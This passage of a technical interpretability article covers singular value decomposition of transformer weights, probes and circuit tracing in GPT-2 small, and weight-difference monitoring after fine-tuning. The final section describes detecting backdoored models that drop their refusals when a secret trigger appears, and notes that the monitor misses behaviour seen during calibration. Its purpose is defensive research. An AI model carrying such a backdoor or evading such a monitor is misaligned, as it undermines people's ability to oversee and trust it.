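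They also argue that trained substitutes introduce approximation errors, while singular directions stay faithful to the original weights. This is true because the units sum exactly to the matrix, but any complete basis has the same property, including the neurons, which also need no training. The method's exactness and low compute requirements are reasons to try it first, but they don't establish that its units correspond to concepts better than neurons or trained features do. Results on GPT-2 also leave open how the method works in models with gated MLPs.

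### Linear probes and what they miss

A researcher who has a concept in mind can search for it with a linear probe, a classifier that computes $p\cdot x + b$ from an activation vector $x$. For instance, a probe might predict that a sentence is in French if the result is positive. Training on labelled examples sets the vector $p$ and the number $b$. If the probe is accurate on new examples, a single dot product can extract the information from the activations.

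A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, which is a known weakness of probing. Franco and colleagues add that a probe's accuracy depends on the dataset and the type of probe, and that a probe can memorise its training examples.

The running example, $W = 5\,u_1e_1^\top + 1\,u_2e_2^\top$, shows this weakness. Suppose the third coordinate of the input is $+3$ for French text and $-3$ for all other text, and the other two coordinates are unrelated to language. A probe with $p = e_3$ is always right, but $W$ maps $e_3$ to zero, so its output does not depend on whether the text is French.

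### How much of a probe direction a component reads

Here the weights can add what the probe lacks. The read directions $v_1,\dots,v_r$ of a component span its read subspace, and the share of the probe's squared length inside that subspace is

$$\rho(p) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{r}(v_k\cdot p)^2}{\|p\|^2}.$$

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the same kind of sum for activation vectors and calls it the energy in a singular subspace. Its application to probe directions, and the weighting and tests that follow, are derivations rather than published procedures. The probe and the read directions must also use the same coordinates, so the read directions should be folded for a probe on the raw stream and unfolded for a probe on the normalised stream.

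In the example, $\rho(e_3) = 0$ and $\rho(e_2) = 1$. For a real attention head, the baseline is the expected share for a random direction, $r/d_{model}$. For a head in GPT-2 small, this is $64/768 \approx 0.083$, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The highest share among 144 heads would often reach 0.12 by chance, even though 0.12 looks high for a single head.

The share is uninformative for an MLP input matrix. Such a matrix has more rows than columns and usually has full rank, so its read subspace is the whole stream, and every probe and every random vector has a share of 1. The share is more useful for comparing probes trained on neuron activations with the read subspace of the output matrix. In GPT-2 small, that subspace covers 768 of the 3,072 neuron dimensions, so the expected share by chance is 0.25, and a much lower or higher value is informative.

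Even in attention heads, the bare share counts a direction with a tiny singular value as much as the largest one. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) confirmed that all the head matrices it examined in GPT-2 small have the full rank of 64. It also computed their effective rank, a measure that equals 64 if all singular values are the same and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. To take the gains into account, one can compare the component's squared gain along $p$ with its average over all directions:

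$$G(p) = \frac{d_{model}\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(v_k\cdot p)^2}{\|p\|^2\,\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

This measure has an expected value of 1 for a random direction, so it also works for MLP matrices. In the example, $G(e_1) \approx 2.9$, $G(e_2) \approx 0.12$ and $G(e_3) = 0$. But $e_2$ accounted for 94 per cent of the mean squared output in the earlier calculation, because the inputs along it are large. A direction with a low weighted overlap therefore has a low gain, but it can still account for much of the output.

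A low overlap can also miss information that arrives by another route. Keep the third coordinate at $+3$ for French and $-3$ otherwise, but now let the second coordinate be $+2$ for French and $-2$ otherwise. Several probes are now perfectly accurate:

| Probe direction | Accuracy | Share in the read subspace of $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | 100% | 0 |
| $(0, 2, 3)$ | 100% | 0.31 |
| $(0, 1, 0)$ | 100% | 1 |

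All three rows use the same component, and its output along $u_2$ perfectly separates French from other text. The rows differ only in the probe, which depends on the training method.

A more reliable quantity is the difference $\delta$ between the average activation for French text and the average for other text. If the second coordinate is unrelated to language, $\delta = (0, 0, 6)$ and $W\delta = 0$, so the two groups have the same average output. If the second coordinate tracks language, $\delta = (0, 4, 6)$ and $W\delta = 4u_2$. In both cases $W\delta$ correctly shows, without a probe, whether the difference reaches the component's output. But the component may respond to something that merely accompanies French in the sample, such as the topic, and later layers may ignore the result.

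### Which random baselines to use

Uniformly random directions are the easiest baseline, but they are often too weak. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and both probes and trained weights may align with those high-variance directions for reasons unrelated to the concept. Probes trained on shuffled labels or unrelated concepts share this bias, so they are a stricter baseline. For the weights, one can compare with other heads in the same layer or randomly rotate the read directions while keeping the singular values.

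A prominent result about how concept directions are arranged shows why such checks are needed. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged it by obtaining similar results from random substitutes.

Random subspaces used as a control also need the same dimension as the real one. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) used this control in small networks that first memorise a task and later learn its general rule. In a transformer, keeping about 13 of the 128 directions in the MLP input matrix preserved 99.8 per cent accuracy, while random subspaces of equal rank were not enough to perform the computation. The contrast was weaker in a plain MLP because the subspace it needed covered most of the directions, and a random subspace that large contains much of the right one by chance. Overlap alone is useless for full-rank matrices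 for the same reason.

### The SVD of a probe's own weights

Some papers apply the SVD to the probe instead of the model. A probe with several outputs has a weight matrix with one row for each. The right singular vectors of this matrix show which activation directions the probe uses, but not which components of the model read them.

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained linear probes to estimate the distance of objects in an image. They then projected the activations onto the probe's top $k$ singular directions and ran the same probe on the result without retraining it. For the MAE model, 32 directions recovered over 98 per cent of the probe's original performance. DINOv2, whose original probe was far more accurate, needed at least 64. The probe performed very poorly on activations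 projected onto random subspaces of the same size, and on activations with the top directions removed.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the linearly decodable depth information lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A frozen probe uses only the activation components along its own singular directions, so removing the strongest ones is bound to worsen its predictions. The same information might still exist elsewhere in the activations. In the French example above, a probe on the third coordinate fails once that coordinate is removed, although the second coordinate still identifies French. Training a new probe on the remaining activations would test whether they still contain linearly decodable depth information.

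*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) stacked probe vectors for different kinds of harmful content in a language model and took the SVD of the stack. In all but the second-to-last layer, one singular direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of the total squared length. This mostly means that the probes are nearly parallel. For $n$ probes of equal length with the same cosine $c$ between each pair, the top direction's share is

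$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n},$$

which is close to $c$ when $n$ is large. The probes might agree because the model has a general direction for harmfulness, or because they all learned to recognise the same harmless examples. To learn whether the model uses that direction, one would still have to compare it with the read directions of the model's own matrices, or intervene on it.

### The case against activations alone

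Probes and sparse autoencoders both start from activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq) argues that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations rather than features of the model, meaning the variables that the model's own computations use.

They also argue that activations can reflect structure in the data that the model doesn't use. Text reflects countless regularities of the world, and no finite model can exploit all of them. For example, if a model's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve but the model treats them as independent, the curve will still appear in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for something the model has learned.

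They also describe an MLP layer that approximates $x^2$. A version with three neurons is enough to show the problem. For $x$ between 0 and 3, let the activations be

$$h = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)\big)$$

and let the output be $h_1 + 2h_2 + 2h_3$. At $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$ this gives 0, 1, 4 and 9. The only direction of $h$ that matters is $(1,2,2)/3$. If one looks for the direction along which the four activation vectors vary most, the answer is about $(0.78, 0.57, 0.26)$, which accounts for 95 per cent of the variance but has a cosine of only 0.81 with the direction that matters. The SVD of the output weights returns $(1,2,2)/3$ exactly, with singular value 3.

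Weights can also determine how to divide a space into features. If a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, a sparse autoencoder with four features will probably learn one per combination, because then only one is active at a time. But if the next matrix reads colour with gain 3 and shape with gain 1 along perpendicular directions, its SVD recovers colour and shape.

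The plain SVD doesn't solve the general problem. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer whose 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and write the results to a stream of 10,000 dimensions. The output matrix has at most 10,000 perpendicular read directions, so it can't have one for each function. Its SVD would rule out the 30,000 or more dimensions that the matrix ignores, but it wouldn't separate the functions in the remaining dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues later tried to go further with VPD, which decomposes weights into overlapping parts.

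Commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raised several objections. One said that the examples are reasons for caution but not a conclusive argument, and the authors agreed, which is why the title says "may". Another found that the direction in the $x^2$ example can be recovered from the gradients of the output with respect to the activations. But those gradients depend on the output weights, so the method no longer uses activations alone.

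A more basic disagreement is about the purpose of the decomposition. One reader argued that features which divide concepts up differently from the model are still useful, because the model's later computations may reveal how it divides them. The authors replied that the neurons also represent the activations completely, and that the entire task is to work out the model's own variables from such a basis. The reader answered that most of the value of sparse autoencoders lies in finding concepts that people understand, so knowing that a layer represents red squares is useful whether or not the model treats "red" and "square" as separate variables. The reader's position seems reasonable for a monitor that only needs to detect a concept, but the authors have the better case when the goal is to explain how the model reaches an answer.

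Using more layers doesn't fully solve the problem either. A commenter pointed out, and the authors agreed, that if an MLP only rotates its input, a transcoder trained on that layer would still split a curve in the data into separate features, even though the model doesn't use the curve.

The most direct objection to weight-based methods is that weights alone have no meaning. A classifier may separate A from B, but we can't tell from its weights what A and B are, and the same weights could be safe for one kind of input and dangerous for another. Vocabulary projection provides part of the missing meaning near the input and output of a language model, where the residual stream is close to tokens. Interpreting the middle layers, or any read direction over neurons, requires recorded inputs.

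Another commenter recommended changing a suspected feature during a run and checking whether the output responds as expected. This can expose a probe that has found a pattern in the data that the model does not use. The same commenter warned that, because features overlap, the best vector for detecting a feature may not be the best one for changing it. A detector should avoid responding to other features, while a change should affect only the intended one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that even a successful intervention can mislead, because replacing activations along a subspace can have the intended effect on the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

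## Testing directions by intervention and tracing them through circuits

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a singular direction is to delete it and see what changes. For direction $i$ of a weight matrix $W$, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Removing a matrix's $i$th singular component subtracts $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$ from its output on an input $x$ and leaves the other terms unchanged. For an OV matrix, the edit has to be made to one of the two factors. Replacing $W_V$ with $W_V(I - v_iv_i^\top)$ works, because $W_OW_Vv_i = \sigma_iu_i$. The edit needs no data or training, but measuring its effect requires running the model on text.

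Deletion sets the direction's reading to zero, a value that may never occur in practice. If the readings are always positive, deletion also removes a constant that later layers may depend on, which can cause damage unrelated to the information the direction carries. Fixing the reading at its average instead removes only the variation between tokens, but computing the average requires data.

### Deleting fire and ice

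Millidge and Black deleted single directions from head 3 of layer 22 in GPT-2 medium, the head with unrelated directions for cold, rain and dogs. They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" substantially more than deleting the head's other directions did. Deleting an ice direction raised that log-probability.

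Deleting a direction removes its contribution to a token's logit, so the logit rises if that contribution was negative. For example, an ice direction might lower the logit for "fire".

Deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black attribute this to redundancy because many layers seem to do similar processing, and the remaining ones still promote the word. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads with up to 64 OV directions each, so the edit removes one of about 24,600 directions. Later components can also compensate for a deleted one, an effect called self-repair. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a direction, although a large effect is good evidence that it does. Deleting every fire-related direction at once would test the redundancy explanation, but Millidge and Black had not tried this. The edit that helped CLIP on Waterbirds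 removed many directions together.

### Measuring the overlap between heads

A write direction can affect a later head only if that head reads it. The overlap between the two is a property of the weights, so one can look for connections between heads without running the model. An earlier head can feed a later head's queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues measure each kind of connection with a composition score,

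$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_2W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\,\|W_1\|_F}.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and $W_2$ is the matrix that reads its output: the later head's OV matrix for values, $W_{QK}$ for keys and $W_{QK}^\top$ for queries.

In GPT-2 small, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found this score too noisy to use. Pairs of heads that communicate, according to earlier experiments, did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore replaced $W_1$ with one of its singular terms, $\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$. The singular value then cancels, leaving

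$$\mathrm{CS}_i = \frac{\|W_2u_i\|}{\|W_2\|_F} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \tau_k^2\,(r_k\cdot u_i)^2}{\sum_k \tau_k^2}},$$

where $\tau_k$ and $r_k$ are the singular values and read directions of $W_2$. Apart from a constant factor, the square of this score is the weighted overlap $G$ from the discussion of probes, applied to a write direction instead of a probe. A random direction in 768 dimensions scores about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

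The formula also explains why the whole-matrix score is so noisy. The square of this score is the average of the individual directions' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. Suppose a head has 64 equal singular values, and one direction scores 0.3 while the other 63 score 0.036, the chance level. The strong direction scores about eight times chance, but the whole head scores only about 0.052, which is easy to miss among 144 heads.

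### The inhibition signal

We can check whether a high score is right only in a model whose connections are already known. Most of this work uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary" (the indirect object), not "John" (the subject). The prompt about Simon, Andrew and a basketball was another example of this task.

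In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads pass this information to mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy the other name to the output. A label such as 9.9 gives the layer and the head, both counted from zero.

Merullo and colleagues compared each write direction of the four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) with the query side of mover head 9.9. Each inhibition head had one outlier direction. In head 8.6, it scored five standard deviations above the head's average, whereas the largest of 64 random scores would typically be between two and three above. Duplicate-token head 3.0 has two such directions, which feed the inhibition heads' values. They found no outlier for the one key-side connection they examined, from a previous-token head to an induction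 head.

To test whether the overlap matters when the model runs, they defined an inhibition score as head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the outlier direction from one inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14 per cent, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. They also tried keeping one direction in each inhibition head and deleting the rest. The score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the outlier directions and to 0.04 when they kept the directions with the largest singular values, so ranking directions by singular value would have missed the signal.

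They then tested what the signal represents on 200 prompts, half with the subject's name first and half with the indirect object's name first. They replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its outlier direction. Large multiples of one sign shifted head 9.9's attention away from whichever name came first, and large multiples of the other sign shifted it away from the second name. The replacement vector comes from the weights and contains nothing about the names in the prompt, so the direction represents a position in the text. Random heads and other directions did not have this effect.

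A change in attention need not change the prediction, and an intervention may work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. To address both points, Merullo and colleagues copied the activity along the inhibition directions between minimally different prompts. This removed 97.5 per cent of the average logit difference between the two names and switched the prediction in 35 per cent of cases. These directions, which were taken from the weights, came fairly close to a vector that other researchers had optimised for this purpose. That vector removed 111.5 per cent of the difference, which reverses the average preference, and switched 45.1 per cent of predictions. The results still don't rule out an abnormal pathway, because an illusory direction can also have large effects. The deletions are better evidence against one, since they remove a signal that the model itself produces.

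### From two names to a shopping list

On web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists. For example, they attend from a comma to the items before it, which would help the model avoid repeating them. Merullo and colleagues built a "laundry list" task to study this. The first sentence lists several objects to buy, the second repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing object. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list grows and tends to choose the last object.

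The researchers could steer head 9.9 to every object by using three inhibition directions from different heads, but not by using only one. When they varied the activity along all three, they found separate regions in which the head attended to the first object, the second and so on. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up. They think this is why long lists are hard for the model.

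Setting the three directions to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51 per cent, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The intervention requires knowing the position of the right answer, so the gain measures how much the directions control the model's choice and doesn't give the model a way to solve more problems on its own.

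Researchers can also use the composition score to look for connections that nobody has studied. Starting from the outlier direction of head 7.9, Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the known circuit from the weights alone. When they searched for other heads that feed the queries of head 9.9, they found four new ones, and head 8.3 had the strongest connection of the four.

Working out what head 8.3 does required examining its behavior on data. It tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In constructed sentences, it attended to "pork" much more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". But adding head 8.3's write direction to the residual stream changed head 9.9's attention only slightly on average, and the effect was inconsistent across examples. The two heads are likely connected, based on their weights, but the purpose of the connection is still uncertain.

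### Tracing an attention score to its sources

A composition score is the same for every prompt. Franco and Crovella argue that the singular directions that matter depend on the input, so their method starts from one attention score in one run. They apply it to heads that give more than half their attention to a single source token, and leave out attention to the first token, which heads often attend to when they have nothing to move. The trace then proceeds as follows:

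1. Split the attention score into its singular terms and, as in the earlier sparsity counts, discard the largest set whose sum is zero or less. Call the remaining set $S$.
2. For each earlier head, take the vector $o_i$ that it added to the destination token, and compute
$$c = \sum_{k\in S}\sqrt{\sigma_k}\;u_k\cdot o_i.$$
Do the same for the source token, using $v_k$.
3. Keep the smallest group of earlier heads that supplies at least 70 per cent of the total.
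4. Repeat the process for each of these heads that also gives most of its attention to one token.

The first step filters out most of what earlier heads write. Suppose $S$ contains one direction, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $\sigma = 4$. Head A adds $(2, 1)$ to the token and head B adds $(0.1, 8)$. Head B changes the stream far more, but it contributes 0.2, while head A contributes 4. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions, too many heads appeared important and most of the known circuit was missing. With the filter, inhibition head 8.6 stood out as a source for mover head 10.0.

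The formula for $c$ is only an approximation, however. Since a QK term is a product, the exact amount that an earlier head adds to the score through the destination token is

$$\sum_{k\in S}\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot o_i)(v_k\cdot x_j),$$

apart from the normaliser. The published formula leaves out the source token's reading, $v_k\cdot x_j$. Take two directions with singular values of 1 and source readings of 10 and 1. If one head adds 1 along the first direction and another adds 3 along the second, the published formula ranks the second head higher, 3 to 1. The exact contributions are 10 and 3, in the opposite order. Using the exact expression would cost almost nothing, because the trace has already recorded the source token.

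The directions in $S$ are fairly consistent across prompts and fit what each head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly uses one direction. Head 8.6 repeatedly uses about six. Head 3.0 uses a broad set, as one would expect from a head that checks whether two tokens are identical. When no single token gets most of their attention, these heads use entirely different directions.

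Franco and Crovella traced connections backwards from the three mover heads on 256 prompts. The most frequent connections involve 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known circuit heads that such a trace could reach. The other ten could be errors or real parts of the circuit that earlier work missed. Head 2.8, which earlier work did not discuss, attends to the verb of giving and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6.

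### Removing and strengthening the traced signal

To test a connection, Franco and Crovella project the earlier head's output onto the directions in $S$ and subtract this projection. In a local test, they subtract it only from the input to the later head. In a global test, they subtract it from the earlier head's output, which removes it from the input to every later component. They also try adding the projection instead of subtracting it, to see whether a stronger signal helps.

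Removing the signal made the model worse at the task for almost all the connections tested, while strengthening it made the model better. A local edit usually left the stream vector with a cosine above 0.999 with the original and changed its length by less than 1 per cent. The effect of such small edits on the prediction is good evidence that the trace finds directions the model uses.

As a control, the researchers compared each signal with the same number of singular directions from outside $S$. Those directions were likely to have less effect anyway, because $S$ already contained the ones with the largest positive contributions. The comparison supports the split between signal and noise, but it doesn't show that singular directions work better than another basis would.

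In some exceptions, local edits to the input of mover head 9.6 lowered its attention score, as intended, but improved the model's answers. Removing the signals from heads 0.9 and 0.11 together did more damage than removing either alone, which suggests parallel paths. Testing one connection can therefore underestimate its importance when another path carries similar information.

The trace does not require an altered version of the text. It covers attention heads but not MLP layers, and it follows only positive contributions to a score. Franco and Crovella note that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token, so a complete account would have to include them.

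### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues include MLP layers and let training choose the directions. They assign a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 to every singular direction in GPT-2 small, keep the model's weights fixed and minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_m(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\sum_k m_k.$$

The first term keeps the masked model's predictions $p_m$ close to the original predictions $p$. The second term pushes the mask values towards zero. A direction counts as kept if its final mask value is above 0.01.

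For OV and MLP matrices, a low mask value does not delete a direction. Each prompt has a corrupted partner with a small change that alters the correct answer, and each singular term becomes

$$\sigma_k\,v_k\cdot\big(m_k\,x + (1-m_k)\,x_{\text{corrupt}}\big)\,u_k.$$

With $m_k = 0$, the direction still operates, but on the corrupted prompt's activations. In QK matrices the mask just scales the term.

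They trained masks for the indirect object identification, greater-than and pronoun tasks, using 1,000 to 2,000 training prompts for each. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first. In the pronoun task, it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
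|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Choosing directions with the masks gave a much lower KL divergence than choosing them by singular value or at random. The masks also had high values in heads of the known circuit, especially the mover heads, although the training objective contains no information about it.

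The indirect object mask keeps about 9 per cent of the roughly 37,000 directions in GPT-2 small that have nonzero singular values. That leaves about 3,200 directions, far too many for a person to inspect one by one. Ahmad and colleagues also report a sparsity of 98.66 per cent for this task, but that figure counts directions whose singular values were zero from the start. Their figure of 91.32 per cent, which excludes those directions, is more informative.

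The corrupted prompt also makes the task easier than it appears from the percentages. If it has the same sentence structure as the original, directions with a mask of zero can still carry the information that a name should come next, so the kept directions mainly have to supply what differs between the prompts, such as which name is correct. The result is evidence that this difference passes through a limited set of directions, but it doesn't show that 9 per cent of them could do the whole task.

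Exact match may be too strict a measure for greater-than, where the masked model scored only 0.33. If it counts how often the masked model gives the same top answer as the full model, a different year would count as a mismatch even if it was valid. After "1314", for example, any ending from 15 to 99 is valid. Without an accuracy figure, we can't tell how often the masked model still chose a later year. The total probability of valid years would be a better measure.

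The random-rotation control suggested for token lists would help here too, because training might find a small set of directions that is sufficient in almost any basis.

### Three directions in one mover head

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single head performs several separate functions, each along its own singular direction. Their main example is the QK matrix of mover head 9.6.

| Direction, ranked by singular value | Proposed function | Mask value |
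|---|---|---|
| 1 | attends to the first token | 0.53 |
| 7 | separates names from actions | 0.64 |
| 28 | marks names, especially on first mention | 0.97 |

The first direction gives the opening token a score 20 to 25 times larger than any later token's, whatever the prompt. On the 28th direction, "Kevin" scores 5.22 at its first mention and 2.07 at its second, while "the" scores 0.50. The 28th direction has the highest mask value of the three directions despite ranking only 28th.

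The label for the 28th direction does not fit perfectly. The word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85, higher than the second mention of "Kevin". In these prompts "and" stands between the two names, so the direction may partly respond to words near a name. A prompt where "and" joins two verbs would help test this.

The effect of one direction on a head's output also depends on the other directions, so separate directions need not have separate functions. In a QK matrix, the directions' terms add up to one score for each token, and a softmax then divides attention among the tokens according to their scores. Suppose the first direction gives the opening token a score of 6 and the 28th gives a name a score of 5, with all other scores at zero. The name gets 27 per cent of the attention shared between these two tokens. Deleting the first direction raises that to 99 per cent, although the 28th direction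 has not changed.

Directions can also share a function. In the greater-than task, the model has to find the two-digit token that the answer must exceed. Six directions in head 9.1 each give this token the highest score in at least 72 per cent of prompts. One of them does so in 90.9 per cent of prompts and so looks like part of the mechanism, but its mask value is close to zero, and the masked model does the task without it.

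Some directions perform their proposed functions only weakly. The 20th direction of mover head 10.0 favours the indirect object in 54 to 59 per cent of cases, where random choice between the two names would give 50. Ahmad and colleagues compare this with the model's success rate, but the model's rate is 79 per cent in their own results.

They acknowledge having no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match the model's subroutines. They also analyse each matrix separately, which can hide interactions between components. The masks can only scale fixed directions, so if a function lies between two singular directions, the mask has to keep both. The evidence supports the weaker claim that different directions of one head respond to different properties of the input. Showing that two directions are separate functions would require deleting each alone, then both together,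 and checking that the joint effect on the output equals the sum of the separate effects.

### Swapping pronouns

One causal test uses the pronoun task and OV directions whose top tokens include pronouns. For example, the second direction of head 9.7 promotes "his" and "he". Its average reading is $+0.115$ on prompts about men and $-0.453$ on prompts about women.

A direction with a gendered token list does not necessarily help the model choose a pronoun. The top direction of head 11.7 promotes "herself" and "her" and has a singular value of 22.07, far above the others that Ahmad and colleagues list. But its average readings are 0.755 for men and 0.774 for women, so it adds nearly the same vector in both cases, and its mask value is almost zero.

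For the intervention, the researchers replaced the reading of each selected direction with its average for the opposite gender. They multiplied the change by an amplification factor and added it to the final residual stream. They did this for either all the selected directions or only those for the prompt's own gender.

| Directions changed | Amplification | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
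|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| All | 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| All | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Own gender only | 1 | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| Own gender only | 2 | 43.0% | 12.3% |
| Own gender only | 5 | 100% | 99.1% |

Ahmad and colleagues report that the intervention flips pronouns with perfect accuracy, but this requires amplification. Adding enough of a vector that promotes "she" to the final residual stream will make "she" more likely, whether or not the model normally relies on that vector. The rows without amplification are more informative because their activity levels occur in real runs. In those rows, the result is strong for "he" and very weak for "she".

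Part of that asymmetry may be an artefact. Each extra unit of amplification between 1 and 5 moves the average logit difference by about 2.7 in both groups. The published formula implies that the unamplified swap should also move it by about 2.7, but the swap moves it by 3.6 on "he" prompts and 1.8 on "she" prompts. The same discrepancy of about 0.9, always in favour of "she", appears when only some of the directions change. A constant shift from another part of the procedure would explain this. Without the shift, both average differences would be close to zero, and the flip rates would probably be much more alike. Running the code with an amplification of zero would settle this, because the predictions should then not change at all.

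Even with this correction, the unamplified swap would remove nearly all of the average preference for the right pronoun. That is decent evidence that these directions contribute to the choice. But the test doesn't measure indirect effects, because changing the final stream bypasses any later layer that would have read a direction from layer 9 or 10.

### Beyond GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and did not establish whether their method works for larger models, harder reasoning tasks or instruction-tuned systems. Franco and Crovella traced circuits only in the same model and only for indirect object identification. However, they found that attention scores were also sparse on 256 unrelated text samples, so the sparsity isn't limited to that task.

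Merullo and colleagues also looked for the inhibition signal in Pythia-160M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 but trained differently. They found one inhibition head, 6.6, that communicates with mover head 9.5 mainly through a single direction. Adding this direction from the fully trained model to earlier checkpoints strengthened the inhibition, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition. This replication is useful because it shows that the mechanism is not specific to GPT-2's training. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy on the laundry list task also fell as the lists grew, though more slowly. They did not examine whether those models use the same mechanism.

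The weight-based search is harder in the many newer models that use rotary position encoding, because their QK matrices change with the distance between tokens. For this reason, Merullo and colleagues could not compute clean composition scores for queries and keys. Connections through values don't have this problem. For queries and keys, one could use $W_Q^\top R_{t-s}W_K$ to compute a separate score for each distance $t-s$ and check whether the same write direction stands out at all of them.

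## Singular vectors of the change made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of texts. Developers often publish a language model's weights from both before and after this step, so anyone can subtract one matrix from the other:

$$\Delta W = W_{post} - W_{base}.$$

For an input $x$, the fine-tuned matrix outputs the base matrix's output plus $\Delta W\,x$. The SVD of $\Delta W$ splits that extra term into components along the left singular vectors.

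### Why the difference can be easier to read

Take the running example as the base matrix, $W_{base} = 5\,u_1e_1^\top + 1\,u_2e_2^\top$, and suppose fine-tuning teaches it to write half of the third input coordinate along $u_2$. The new matrix is

$$W_{post} = 5\,u_1e_1^\top + u_2\,(e_2 + 0.5\,e_3)^\top.$$

The SVD of the fine-tuned matrix still has two terms. Training has only turned the second read direction by about 27 degrees and raised its singular value from 1 to 1.12. The difference between the fine-tuned and original matrices, $\Delta W = 0.5\,u_2e_3^\top$, has a single term, which describes the new behaviour exactly.

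Real differences are often close to low rank too. Training on one token changes a matrix by a rank-one outer product $g\,x^\top$, where $x$ is the matrix's input and $g$ is an error signal. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that repeated training on the same input still gives a change of rank one, because every step has the same $x$. Fine-tuning on many texts gives a higher rank, but texts with something in common can still change the matrix mostly along a few directions. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular, memory-efficient form of fine-tuning, the change has low rank by design. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product is $\Delta W$.

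The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights contains only what training changed, but much of that change may have little to do with any particular behaviour. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight changes acted on them, for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Before treating a strong effect on a token as suspicious, one therefore needs to check whether ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model show it too.

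### Monitoring a model with its weight changes

Zhong and Raghunathan use the difference to monitor a model while it runs. Their method needs both sets of weights and ordinary conversations, but no examples of the behaviour it should catch:

1. In each layer, subtract the base version of the attention output matrix (all heads together) and of the MLP output matrix. These are the two matrices that write to the residual stream.
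2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 write directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 per layer. The read directions are patterns over head outputs or neurons, so they lie outside the stream.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. At each token, compute the cosine between the stream after the layer and each write direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
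4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

The activation projections described earlier used read directions. This comparison uses the write direction, so it measures how much of the residual stream lies along the direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output. Other layers may also have contributed to that component.

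The monitor uses the recorded range instead of a threshold chosen from examples. Suppose $n-1$ normal inputs have set the range for one direction and another normal input arrives. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the lowest value, and equally likely to have the highest, so the new one falls outside the range with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most $2t/n$. For a 32-layer model, this bound is about 10 per cent after 45,000 conversations if the monitor skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens. The measured rates were far lower, probably because an input that falls outside one range tends to fall outside several.

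This argument assumes that later traffic resembles earlier traffic. It also means that the monitor detects a behaviour mainly when it first appears. If the behaviour occurs during calibration, the range widens and later cases can fall within it.

### Tests on backdoors and unlearned topics

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Zhong and Raghunathan tested models based on Llama 2 7B that refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present.

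| Training method | Trigger | Triggered cases flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
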